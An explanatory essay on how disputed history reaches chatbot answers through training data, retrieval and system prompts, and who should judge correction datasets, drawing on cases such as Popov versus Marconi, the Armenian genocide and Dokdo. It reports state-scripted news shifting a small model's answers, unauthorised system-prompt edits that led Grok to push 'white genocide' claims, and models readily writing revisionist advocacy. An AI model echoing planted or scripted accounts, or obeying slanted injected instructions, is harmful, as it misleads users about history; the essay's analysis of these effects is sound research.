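# Who should decide corrections to AI training data on disputed history

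## How accounts of the past get into a chatbot's answers

Training data is the text from which a language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, learns to write its answers. Much of that text is about the past, and some of it covers matters on which nations, political movements or historians disagree. Governments, advocacy groups and scholars now offer text meant to correct what models write on these matters, or plant it where a model is likely to pick it up. Developers, the companies and institutes that train models and control their data, have no settled procedure for accepting or refusing such text. What a correction can achieve and who can make one depend on how a model produces its answers.

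This section uses the dispute over who invented radio as an example. The Russian physicist Alexander Popov demonstrated a receiver in St Petersburg in May 1895. Guglielmo Marconi applied for a British patent on wireless telegraphy in June 1896. Russia honours Popov with an annual Radio Day, while Italians credit Marconi. When someone asks a chatbot who invented radio, pretraining, post-training, retrieval and the developer's standing instructions all shape the answer.

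### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's first guesses are random. Training then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps until it ranks likely continuations such as "right" or "around" highest. Over enough text, the weights come to reflect which names and events often appear together. A model trained on many sentences linking radio to Marconi will tend to produce his name in text about radio.

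No part of the weights corresponds to a stored article on radio. OpenAI goes further and states that its models keep no copies of their training texts. That fairly describes how the models are designed, but it is too strong as a claim about what they produce. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites earlier experiments that recovered training passages, some with personal information, from a model's output.

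The developer decides what goes into the training data. OpenAI uses freely accessible web pages, data from partners, and material that users, paid trainers and researchers supply. It filters out material such as spam and hate speech, and increasingly adds text that its own models generate. Website owners can use a standard setting to keep their pages out, but they cannot require the developer to include them. But anyone who publishes openly on the web may contribute to the training data without asking, and some outside groups already exploit this.

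A model's store of historical accounts changes slowly. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its model Claude Opus 5, and the versions of 24 July and 30 October 2026 both give the end of May as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. A history of early radio published in June would have stayed outside the model's weights all that time, and could enter only through later training. Once included, it can affect answers in any language and in every product that runs on the model.

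*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swiss public institutions behind the open model Apertus trained its first version on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than a thousand languages. A 500-page book has perhaps 250,000 tokens, or one sixty-millionth of that total. The book's influence may be larger than that share suggests, because the measured effects of added data are not simply proportional to its share of the total.

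Outsiders can rarely see what a corpus contains. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 each year, reported an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Some of the fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies. But Islam and Zaman found a similar gap when they checked the documentation of 41 model releases, all with downloadable weights. Thirty-seven met the criterion for disclosing the size of the corpus, but only two met the criterion for disclosing how it was divided between languages, which a person asking about Popov and Marconi would want to know. Disclosure can also shrink. Meta's first Llama report listed named sources and their proportions, but the later reports that Islam and Zaman examined have no equivalent.

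Apertus is an exception, with all its training datasets open to download. When a model's training data is open, readers can search it for the wording of an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) presented a tool for this in *OLMoTrace*, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps. The tool splits an answer into tokens, finds the longest run starting at each word that also occurs in the training data, and discards any run contained in a longer one. In a worked example about the singer Celine Dion, one of the matches is "performing at a young age and gained". Such a match shows where a phrase occurs in the training data, but not whether that passage, rather than thousands of similar ones, produced the answer.

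### Post-training

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to answer them, using selected examples and ratings. The Apertus developers first trained their two models to imitate sample answers, then rewarded them for solutions that a program could check, then trained them to favour the higher-rated of competing answers. The smaller model also went through a stage based on a published charter of principles.

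After pretraining, a developer can teach a model how to handle a dispute, including whether to give one name or two, how much to hedge, and when to decline to answer. If raters consistently prefer answers that mention rival claimants to the invention of radio, the model is likely to mention rivals for the telephone and the printing press too. The developer chooses the examples and writes the rating rules, so it has more control at this stage than in pretraining, where much of the material comes from the open web.

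A change reaches all users when the developer releases a new version of the model. This is quicker than assembling a new corpus but too slow for an urgent fault. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, it found weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and in some areas of child safety. It addressed most of them by rewriting the chat application's standing instructions and left changes in training for future releases.

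Few outsiders can inspect this stage. Apertus's developers publish its example answers, rated pairs and charter, but Xu and colleagues observe that even the strongest models with downloadable weights typically come without the data, recipes or values behind them.

### Retrieval

Many chatbots can also look things up. When a user asks a question, the software searches for passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model uses both to write its reply, and its weights do not change. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Archives use it as well. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'* (Finn and Khosrowi, 2025) discusses assistants that answer questions from an index of an archive's holdings.

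The user can often switch web search on or off, the developer or its search supplier determines which pages rank highly, and whoever runs a page decides what is on it. If the editors of a widely read article about radio rewrite its opening, a chatbot may reflect the new wording as soon as the search index is updated, which can take hours or days. The rewrite affects only those replies for which the chatbot runs a search that returns the article.

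Retrieval is the easiest of the four places to check, because a reply usually includes links that a reader can open, but the reader cannot see which other pages the search left out or why.

### Standing instructions

Before a conversation begins, the developer gives the model a text, usually called the system prompt, which sets tone and limits and can set policy on disputed matters. Between July and October 2026 Anthropic added to its instructions for Claude Opus 5 a rule that the model should be plain about "settled facts and broad consensus" but should not take sides where a dispute is real. The rule appears in a paragraph about politicians and parties, so it is unclear how far it applies to a question about Popov. Even so, one such sentence can change a great many answers without any retraining.

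Standing instructions can supply a chatbot with facts as well as rules for how to behave. The same document includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Those events fall after the model's training data ends, so its only built-in account of them comes from Anthropic, a party to the events. The notice directs the model to confirm the events, to treat the controls as it would any current political topic, and to refer users to Anthropic's own statement.

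Editing a chatbot's system prompt can change its answers quickly, as two episodes at xAI, the developer of Grok, show. In February 2025 an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users noticed it because xAI had left the prompt visible, and the company withdrew it immediately, Fortune (2025) reported. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change on 14 May that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem was fixed a few hours later.

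The next day Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. In later replies quoted by The Independent, Grok attributed this to the same change. However, a chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the change and the Holocaust response were connected.

Standing instructions usually apply to one product. A company that builds another service on the same model writes its own instructions, and its users may get a different answer about radio. xAI responded to the May episode by publishing its instructions, and Anthropic publishes current and past versions for its chat applications. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic's published text omits sections on memory, past conversations and web search.

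### What happens to a correction typed into a chat

Suppose a user objects that a reply about radio gives Popov too little credit. The software adds the objection to the text of the conversation, and the next reply takes it into account, often with an apology. The objection doesn't change the model's weights, so the next person to ask about radio starts from the same model.

Developers may train later models on saved conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that the company may train on conversations from its services for individuals unless the user opts out, but that it excludes business customers' data by default and never trains on temporary chats. A user's objection might therefore become training data months later, as one remark among an enormous number, but the user cannot find out whether it did or whether it made any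 difference.

Memory features change a chatbot's answers faster and mislead users more easily. A chatbot with memory keeps notes from earlier conversations, or searches those conversations, and uses the results in new ones. The user who defended Popov may find that the chatbot puts Popov first the following week and conclude that the model has learned. But the model hasn't changed, and the note affects only that user's account.

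### Why there is no entry to correct

A model composes each reply afresh from patterns that many texts have left in its weights, with some chance in the choice of words. It has no article on radio, like an encyclopedia's, in which an editor could change a sentence for every later reader.

The language of a question can by itself change whom a chatbot mentions. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages and analysed 75,896 replies. On the invention of radio, Popov appeared in 85 per cent of replies to questions in Russian and about half of replies to questions in other languages, while Marconi appeared in nearly all replies in every language. Across all the disputes, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of that name appearing by about 80 per cent,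 after allowing for the length of the reply, the claimant's prominence and some other factors. Only 4.6 per cent of replies gave a single claimant as settled fact with no mention of a rival. Most of the difference lay in who was mentioned at all, and such omissions are harder to spot and correct than errors.

The form of the question also affects the answer. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, gave 13 models 14 statements about Romania's past in four languages. They asked first for a yes or no, then for a rating from 1 to 10, then for an essay. A model's rating frequently contradicted the yes or no it had just given. When asked the same yes-or-no question four times, the models gave the same answer each time in only 75 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the language. Agreement between languages was nearly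 perfect on the Antonescu regime's responsibility for crimes in the Holocaust in Romania. Answers diverged on whether population, language and culture continued in Dacia after the Romans withdrew, a question tied to rival national claims.

A chatbot's account of an event also varies with the format requested. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five medium-sized models on 500 events about which a state or movement has promoted a distorted version, requesting each in eleven formats. Fact checks and textbook passages stayed closest to the mainstream account, while social media posts, museum labels and commemorative speeches strayed furthest. At most 4.2 per cent of the faulty replies endorsed the distorted version outright. Far more often, they left out or softened the worst facts, or presented the two versions as equals. The exact rates deserve some caution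 because other language models scored the replies and no professional historian helped to write the reference accounts. The pattern still matters for anyone hoping to correct a model, because when a reply omits a fact there is no false sentence to remove.

### An archive with gaps

Historians recognise this problem from their own sources. Lorna Waddington of the University of Leeds writes in *The Presence of Absence* (2026) that "training data is an archive", and no archive is neutral, because people decided what was worth recording, what to digitise and which institutions to trust. In June 2025, Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four gave detailed answers but left out Indigenous practice, which mainstream environmental scholarship documents extensively. When Waddington pointed this out, each supplied the missing material. A newer model, given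 the same question in March 2026, also left it out. These were only a handful of conversations, but the four models could produce the material when prompted, so their training must have included it even though their first answers did not.

Other gaps occur because an account is missing altogether. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, describes asking three chatbots about a schoolgirl's wartime diary that exists only in a privately printed Japanese edition. DeepSeek replied that it could find no public record of the diary, while Gemini and ChatGPT invented its contents. Gemini described the girl as a typist on Saipan, but the real diarist was in the Japanese countryside. Much of the English-language writing about Japan and Saipan concerns the 1944 battle there, and Gemini filled the gap with these common accounts.

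An obvious remedy for either kind of gap is to give the developer better material. A curated dataset is a collection of texts or question-and-answer pairs chosen to teach a model particular content. A dataset on the invention of radio might contain translated reports of Popov's demonstration for use in pretraining, or several hundred model answers that weigh Popov against Marconi for use in post-training. A scholar might assemble one to supply a missing account, and a ministry might use the same format to promote a national hero. Either way, an outside group, the proposer, is asking for a change that could reach millions of people who will never see the dataset, and only the developer can make that change. Who has the authority to accept or reject such a dataset?

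## Mistaken, contested and denied: three kinds of historical claim

Who should judge a dataset depends partly on the kinds of claim it contains. Any competent checker can rule on a list of corrected dates, but a ministry's account of a border needs a judge whose ruling the neighbouring country might also respect. A developer therefore has to sort the claims before choosing who should judge them.

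A plain error is a claim that the evidence refutes and no informed person defends. South Korea's heritage agency gave an example in July 2025, when it invited students to correct what chatbots write about national heritage. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Correcting Inaccurate Historical Information in Generative AI*, a chatbot might say that King Sejo created the Korean alphabet, when it was his father, Sejong, who did.

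A claim is contested if competent scholars who know the evidence still disagree about it, or if it depends on a value or legal judgement. One example is who invented radio. Historians can agree on the dates of Popov's demonstration and Marconi's patent application and still disagree about whether inventing radio means building a receiver or making a system that people could use. Guey and colleagues regard such credit as a fact about the society that gives it. In their tests, 60.5 per cent of replies presented the credit as fully open, and another 34.9 per cent favoured one claimant but mentioned a rival or a dispute.

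Organised denial is the rejection of a well-evidenced event, promoted by a state or movement for its own ends. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals and contaminated the surrounding villages. Ortu and colleagues recount that Soviet officials kept silent or spoke of a small industrial accident, and dismissed reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies. A lone reader who doubts the explosion is simply mistaken, because no campaign is involved, and a historian who lowers a death toll after finding new records is doing ordinary work.

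A developer can replace an error with the correct fact. For a contested claim, it can have the model give the main positions and the reasons for them. For a denied event, the model can state what happened and mention the denial as a fact about its promoters. If the developer treats denial as ordinary disagreement, it creates false balance by presenting a well-supported account and an unsupported one as equals. If it treats a contested claim as an error, it decides the dispute in one side's favor. People who propose corrections have reasons to encourage both mistakes. A government that denies an atrocity will want the matter called contested, and one with a territorial claim will want its rival's position called an error.

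Claims about names and sovereignty can be contested even when the sides agree on nearly all the facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study of factual recall, describes the difficulty this creates for people who write tests. The study took its answers from Wikidata, a public database, which listed Loaita Cay, in the South China Sea, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. The researchers dropped that question, but in similar cases they could only accept Wikidata's choice and note the problem.

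### Three tests for leaving a question open

Philosophers of education have long argued over which questions a teacher should present as open. The British philosopher Michael Hand calls teaching directive when it aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and non-directive when it aims only to help them understand the claim. Developers face a similar choice when they decide whether a model should state a conclusion or describe the positions.

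Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open if people disagree about it. This is attractive because anyone can apply it by observation, without first deciding who is right. A company with users in nearly every country might well prefer a rule that spares it from judging their histories. But people disagree about almost everything, including the shape of the earth. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, points out that the Holocaust would become controversial under this criterion because a small number of people deny it, and asks how many dissenters would be enough. The criterion also rewards campaigning, since a movement can get its view into the answer by creating a disagreement.

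In a 2008 article, Hand defended a different test, the epistemic criterion, under which a question is open only if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. The idea came from an earlier philosopher, Robert Dearden, whom Hand credits in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue* (2007). Hand mainly worries that if a teacher stays neutral wherever people disagree, pupils will conclude that agreement, not evidence, justifies a belief. Hand also argues that a teacher who gets pupils to believe something the evidence does not settle must have used non-rational means, which is indoctrination.

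In *When to teach for belief*, Tillson (2017) shares the conclusion but finds both arguments faulty. He takes one objection from the philosophers Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith, that pupils who get a historical question without an answer may infer only that the teacher wants them to work it out. He also objects that a teacher can give honest reasons that make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. Tillson keeps the criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong has serious consequences, such as the link between smoking and cancer. He adds that a teacher should have expert consensus before teaching a claim as true, because most teachers know their subjects at second hand. This requirement is useful for developers too, because they also rely on second-hand knowledge.

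The most serious objection concerns who decides what is reasonable. Petrovic argues that Hand must explain where the standards of reason come from and why everyone should accept them. Petrovic also describes Brett Bertucio's harsher charge that, under the influence of power, the epistemic criterion ends up resembling the behavioural one. Hand rejects such arguments as relativism and defends the criterion again in *Revisited* (2025). The objection is weaker in history than in morals if archives are open and scholars from several countries can check one another's work. It is much stronger if one government controls the archives and pays the historians.

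Under the political criterion, a question is open when the public values of a liberal democratic state, such as its commitment to basic rights, do not imply an answer. The best case for this criterion is that citizens of different faiths and convictions pay for the same schools, so the state should use its power to promote only what all reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, attributes a restriction of this kind to public reason liberals and argues that it leads to absurd results or undermines itself. Hand, as summarised in Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), replies to this case that limits on state force do not limit teaching, because a teacher who offers good reasons coerces nobody. For example, schools may encourage healthy eating even though a government should not compel anyone to eat well.

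The political criterion grew out of debates about moral questions. On its own, it would leave most questions of historical fact open, because public values can justify condemning a massacre but can't establish whether one took place. It also assumes one state with one set of public values, while a chatbot may serve users in a hundred states.

Some philosophers doubt that any single test is enough. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel finds that the behavioural and political criteria fail in principle on conspiracy theories and that the epistemic criterion is necessary but insufficient. Warnick and Smith object to a strict division between directive and neutral teaching. Their "soft-directive" teacher names the most reasonable position, gives the reasons, and asks pupils to consider why it might be wrong. That would also be a sensible default for a chatbot, although much would still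 depend on wording. Tillson notes that teachers steer pupils with a nod, a raised eyebrow or a missing qualifier. A chatbot can do the same by writing "some historians claim" about one account but not the other.

### The Korean alphabet

Two of the three criteria are easy to apply to the question of who created the Korean alphabet. The court annals record that Sejong created it in 1443 and promulgated it in 1446, and no body of opinion favours Sejo, so the question is closed on the behavioural and epistemic criteria. The political criterion is of little use for a plain fact like this one, because public values have no bearing on it.

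The chatbot's claim in the sample answer that Sejo based the script on a writing system brought from China needs more care. It is wrong about the alphabet's origin, but scholars do discuss outside influences. The historian Gari Ledyard argued that several consonants owe their shapes to 'Phags-pa, a script made for the Mongol rulers of China. Correcting the king's name in a dataset would remove an error, but also teaching models to deny any foreign influence would present one side of a scholarly argument as fact.

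An error does not become a contested claim because officials take an interest in it. The evidence against a chronicle that historians regard as a forgery did not change when South Korea's president raised the chronicle with a state history body.

The heritage agency asked entrants to submit the facts they had corrected by "training the AI directly", along with the AI's new replies. But a screenshot of an improved reply shows only that the AI's answer changed in that one conversation.

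### The Armenian genocide

From 1915 the Ottoman government deported most of its Armenian population. Historians commonly estimate that massacre, hunger and disease killed between 600,000 and 1.5 million Armenians. The International Association of Genocide Scholars affirmed in 1997 that this was genocide, and most specialists agree. The Turkish government accepts that many Armenians died but attributes the deaths to wartime conditions and rejects the term "genocide".

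The matter is open under the behavioural criterion because a government and many of its citizens dispute it. A developer following that criterion would create false balance by presenting the Turkish position as equal to the scholarly one.

The epistemic criterion gives a more useful answer if the developer applies it to each claim separately. Survivors, foreign diplomats and the Ottoman courts martial of 1919 and 1920 all documented the deportation and mass killing of Armenians, so those facts are settled. Calling them genocide is also a claim about intent, because the 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part. A few scholars, including the political scientist Guenter Lewy, have argued that the evidence does not prove a central plan. Most specialists find the evidence of intent sufficient but still debate when the leadership decided on destruction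 and how much local officials contributed.

A model could therefore present the genocide as the conclusion of most scholars, report Turkey's denial, and treat the timing as an open question. The legal term makes denial harder to recognise, because someone who can no longer dispute the deaths can still dispute the word "genocide" and call it a disagreement among lawyers. That argument is easier to make because no international court has ruled on the case.

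The political criterion is again of little help. Genocide violates liberal values, and some states have made denying it a crime, but those values are not evidence of what Ottoman officials intended.

### Dokdo or Takeshima

The islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima are two islets and some rocks in the sea between the countries. Both governments accept that Japan incorporated them in 1905 and that South Korea has kept police there since the 1950s. They disagree about who held title before 1905 and how later acts and treaties affected it. Even a name from neither language can cause offence. *Dokdo is Liancourt Rocks?* (Lee, 2025) reports complaints in South Korea that two Asian airlines used "Liancourt Rocks", a name taken from a French whaling ship, on their seat-screen maps.

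In January 2024 Seo Kyungduk, a professor at Sungshin Women's University in Seoul, asked ChatGPT which country Dokdo belongs to. It replied that the islands were an internationally disputed territory, and gave similar answers in English and Japanese. The Asia Business Daily's *Asked ChatGPT "Whose land is Dokdo?"* reported that Seo sent OpenAI a protest email and a video. Seo considers the islands plainly Korean by history, geography and international law, and found the expression "disputed territory" the most absurd part of the reply. The South Korean government also holds that no territorial dispute exists.

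"Disputed" is accurate as a report of what the two governments assert. International lawyers use the word in much the same way. The Permanent Court of International Justice defined a dispute in 1924 as a disagreement on a point of law or fact. Its successor held in 1950 that whether a dispute exists must be determined objectively, so one party's denial is not enough to end it. Japan takes the same position as South Korea where Japan is the administering state. It says there is no question of sovereignty to resolve over the Senkaku Islands, which it administers and China claims. A developer that dropped "disputed" whenever the administering state objected would also have to drop it for the Senkakus, which would favour Japan.

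Seo's complaint still has some merit when a reply stops at that word, because readers may assume that neither country controls the islands. A better answer would state that South Korea administers them, Japan claims them, and Seoul denies there is anything to settle.

In October 2025 Seo publicised the opposite fault in a Korean product. When users searched for "Japanese territory", the AI summary on Naver, South Korea's largest portal, listed Dokdo, the Northern Territories and the Senkaku Islands as parts of Japan. The text came from Japanese foreign ministry material, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo*. The summary was flawed whichever side has the better legal case, because it presented one government's claims as fact. It was also misleading about who controls the islands, since Russia holds the Northern Territories and South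 Korea holds Dokdo.

Retrieval explains how this could happen. Naver's summary favours material worded like the search, and a ministry that argues for its territorial claims is likely to publish such material. Naver replied that it had acted at once and would draw on more appropriate results. Seo recommended that Koreans keep spreading precise information about Dokdo in many languages. If they do, Naver and other services may retrieve Korean claims in the same way.

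Sovereignty over the islands is an open question by the behavioural criterion. It is also open by the epistemic criterion, as long as lawyers who know the documents reasonably disagree, but who administers the islands is not. The political criterion yields no single answer for a chatbot used in both Seoul and Tokyo if the South Korean and Japanese publics treat different things as settled.

### HistoricalMisinfo and the problem of the answer key

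Ortu and colleagues found omission far more common than outright endorsement when they tested models on HistoricalMisinfo, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) covering 500 events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they prepared a "factual" account from mainstream scholarship and a "revisionist" one that a government or movement has promoted. They wrote prompts for 11 scenarios per event and gave all 5,500 to each of the five models. Three other AI models compared each reply with both accounts and decided by majority vote whether it was closer to the factual one.

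Under neutral prompts, the judges rated between 10.6 per cent (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6 per cent (Mistral-7B) of a model's replies non-factual. When models were asked for the revisionist version, for instance in a post defending a country against false accusations, the rates rose to between 80.7 and 96.9 per cent. The higher rates measure how readily models comply with a request for advocacy, not how often they give non-factual answers to a student's ordinary questions. All five models were small or medium-sized, so neither set of figures can be applied to the leading models of late 2026.

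The three AI judges disagreed a good deal. For GPT-4.1-mini under neutral prompts, one judge found 8.3 per cent of replies non-factual and another found 28.2 per cent. When they graded the faults on a four-point scale, they chose the same grade only 59 per cent of the time. All three placed Grok-3-mini best and Mistral-7B worst under neutral prompts, so the comparison between those two models is more reliable than any single rate. Five graduate students in language technology also rated 30 of the replies. The AI judges' majority verdict matched the students' in 86.2 per cent of cases, but the students agreed with one another only moderately.

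False balance was especially hard to score. It made up 44.7 per cent of the grades given to Grok-3-mini's faulty replies, but the grade also applies when a model neutrally gives opposing arguments because the user asked for them. In one of the 11 scenarios, the user asks for one paragraph supporting a disputed claim and one opposing it.

The reference accounts also have problems. The authors wrote them without professional historians, and one sample entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'" although its factual account dates the launch to 1968. Seven countries supply 84.2 per cent of the events. The authors left out Turkey because they already had other cases of genocide denial, so their results do not cover the Armenian genocide. Replies about Guinea were non-factual 38.4 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent for Germany. The authors suggest that limited documentation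 in English may explain such gaps, but errors in the Guinean reference accounts could also contribute.

The score also combines faults of different kinds. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957 but doesn't name Kyshtym, and the model invents a dam failure. Nobody ever promoted that story, so it is a plain error unrelated to Soviet denial. The judges were also told to accept death tolls higher than the reference figure and penalise only those that minimise the event. This rule is defensible for detecting denial, but it counts exaggerated tolls as factual.

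Measuring error requires someone to decide beforehand what is true, and researchers have decided differently. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) benchmarks models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and the Chinese model Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English. That score reflects what the researchers had chosen to count as a right answer. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested models on four "disputable" East Asian questions and sorted the expected answers by national viewpoint. One question was about the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military held in brothels before and during the Second World War. HistoricalMisinfo instead lists the subject among the atrocities that Japanese textbooks have omitted or softened. Both choices are defensible, because historians have established that the brothels existed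 while governments still argue over responsibility and redress. But a reply that gave the Korean and Japanese positions equal space might pass as neutral in Kim and Kim's test and count as false balance in HistoricalMisinfo.

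## How far a curated dataset can shift a model's answers

A dataset about Popov and Marconi might change every answer a model gives about radio, or hardly any, depending on when in training the developer adds it, how much other text on the subject the model has learned from, and what language people ask in. The most detailed evidence concerns articles that the Chinese state scripts for the country's newspapers. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to trace these articles into training data and look for their effects in models' answers.

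### Scripted news in the training data

The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. In the first study, they compared these with nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus taken from the web. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article that a human reader would generally suspect copying. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched.

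Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it stayed near the overall rate. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked a list of state outlets would still take in most of the copied text. The matches outnumbered Chinese Wikipedia pages by about 41 to 1, but the ratio in a finished corpus is probably lower because many developers add a separate copy of Wikipedia.

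OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised the scripted text. In January 2025 the researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated news, gave five commercial models the first ten words of each, and compared the continuations with the originals. The models reproduced between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they reproduced phrases common on the Chinese web. The companies had very probably trained on such text, but memorisation is not evidence that the text changed the opinions expressed in the models' answers.

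### What 6,400 articles did to a small open model

In the third study, Waight and colleagues gave extra pretraining to Llama 2 13b, a small open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every copy then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

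After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80 per cent of comparisons, against an expected 50 per cent for two identical models. The other two sets of documents moved answers in the same direction, but less. The researchers also asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and a model trained on 64,000 web pages both answered that it is, while a model trained on the same number of scripted news articles answered that "China is a democratic country". The effect carried over to questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the training text, and to a lesser extent to Korean and other languages.

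The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer was the more favourable of two, so a slightly warmer tone counts as much as a reversed conclusion. The conditions also favoured a large effect, because Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text and learned the new articles last, when new text probably has the most influence on a model's weights. The researchers replicated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 but acknowledge that they cannot tell how closely their procedure resembles commercial training. A ministry should expect a much smaller change if a developer mixes its 6,400 articles into trillions of tokens than if the developer trains on them last.

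### The same question in Chinese and English

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model on a different corpus, so the fourth study used an indirect test. If Chinese state media have shaped a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had given in November 2023 to the same question in the two languages. They read both answers in one language so that they could not tell which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

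When AI judges assessed other models of the time, the figure ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern using about 950 questions from real users that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The questions came from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

A gap between languages could have other causes. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, even without government direction. The gap can also be small when a model favours the government in every language. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website that repeats the test with newer models, reports that judges preferred DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers only 59 per cent of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models within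 one language, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek is a Chinese company under Chinese regulation, so training data may not fully explain its model's answers.

### The 37-country comparison

The sixth study looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries where at least 70 per cent of the official language's speakers live, such as Turkmenistan, Hungary and Iceland. In early 2025 the researchers gave four commercial models nearly 5,000 prompts about these countries, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the national-language answers tended to favour its government compared with the English ones. For the countries with the freest press, the national-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or more critical. The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish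 or Chinese instead of English.

This is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much their citizens publish online, and the researchers did not trace any of these countries' media into a corpus as they had for China. They concede that each study alone has more benign explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six together. The argument is strong for China, because they found the text in a corpus, found signs that models had memorised it, and ran an experiment. Even there, the proof that such text shifts answers comes from small open models. The results from commercial models show only the pattern that such a shift would produce.

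Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three families of open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Across eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, the models' stances correlated with those in their training documents at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was already present in most of the models before post-training. This doesn't establish the cause either, but it fits the view that a model's leanings come largely from the balance of its pretraining text.

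Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mostly in one country. If they are right, an English-language campaign for Popov would achieve little against the large amount of existing writing on Marconi. A government promoting its preferred account of its own medieval kings would have a much better chance of changing a model's answers if few others publish in its language.

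### State media in 136 countries

Some languages come close to that description. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora of web pages. The total falls to 58 million without articles that recur in several crawls. State outlets supplied 17.8 per cent of pages in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian, but only 0.2 per cent in Chinese. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64 per cent in CulturaX, partly because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites but not copies elsewhere.

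Li and colleagues separated state media under editorial control from independent outlets, because a state can fund an outlet without controlling what it publishes. State media make up 7.7 per cent of pages in Norwegian Nynorsk and 6.8 per cent in Māori, all from independent public broadcasters. In English, state media of both kinds make up less than 1 per cent of pages, but the controlled outlets' share of that material rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025.

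Part of the rise depends on how outlets are labelled. The researchers applied the 2025 classification to every year, and it counts the parent agency of Voice of America as controlled, which the previous year's classification did not. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent. The steepest increase came after mid-2024, and the researchers attribute it to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. A broadcaster may have good commercial reasons to withhold its archive from AI developers, but doing so increases the share of the remaining news that comes from government-controlled outlets.

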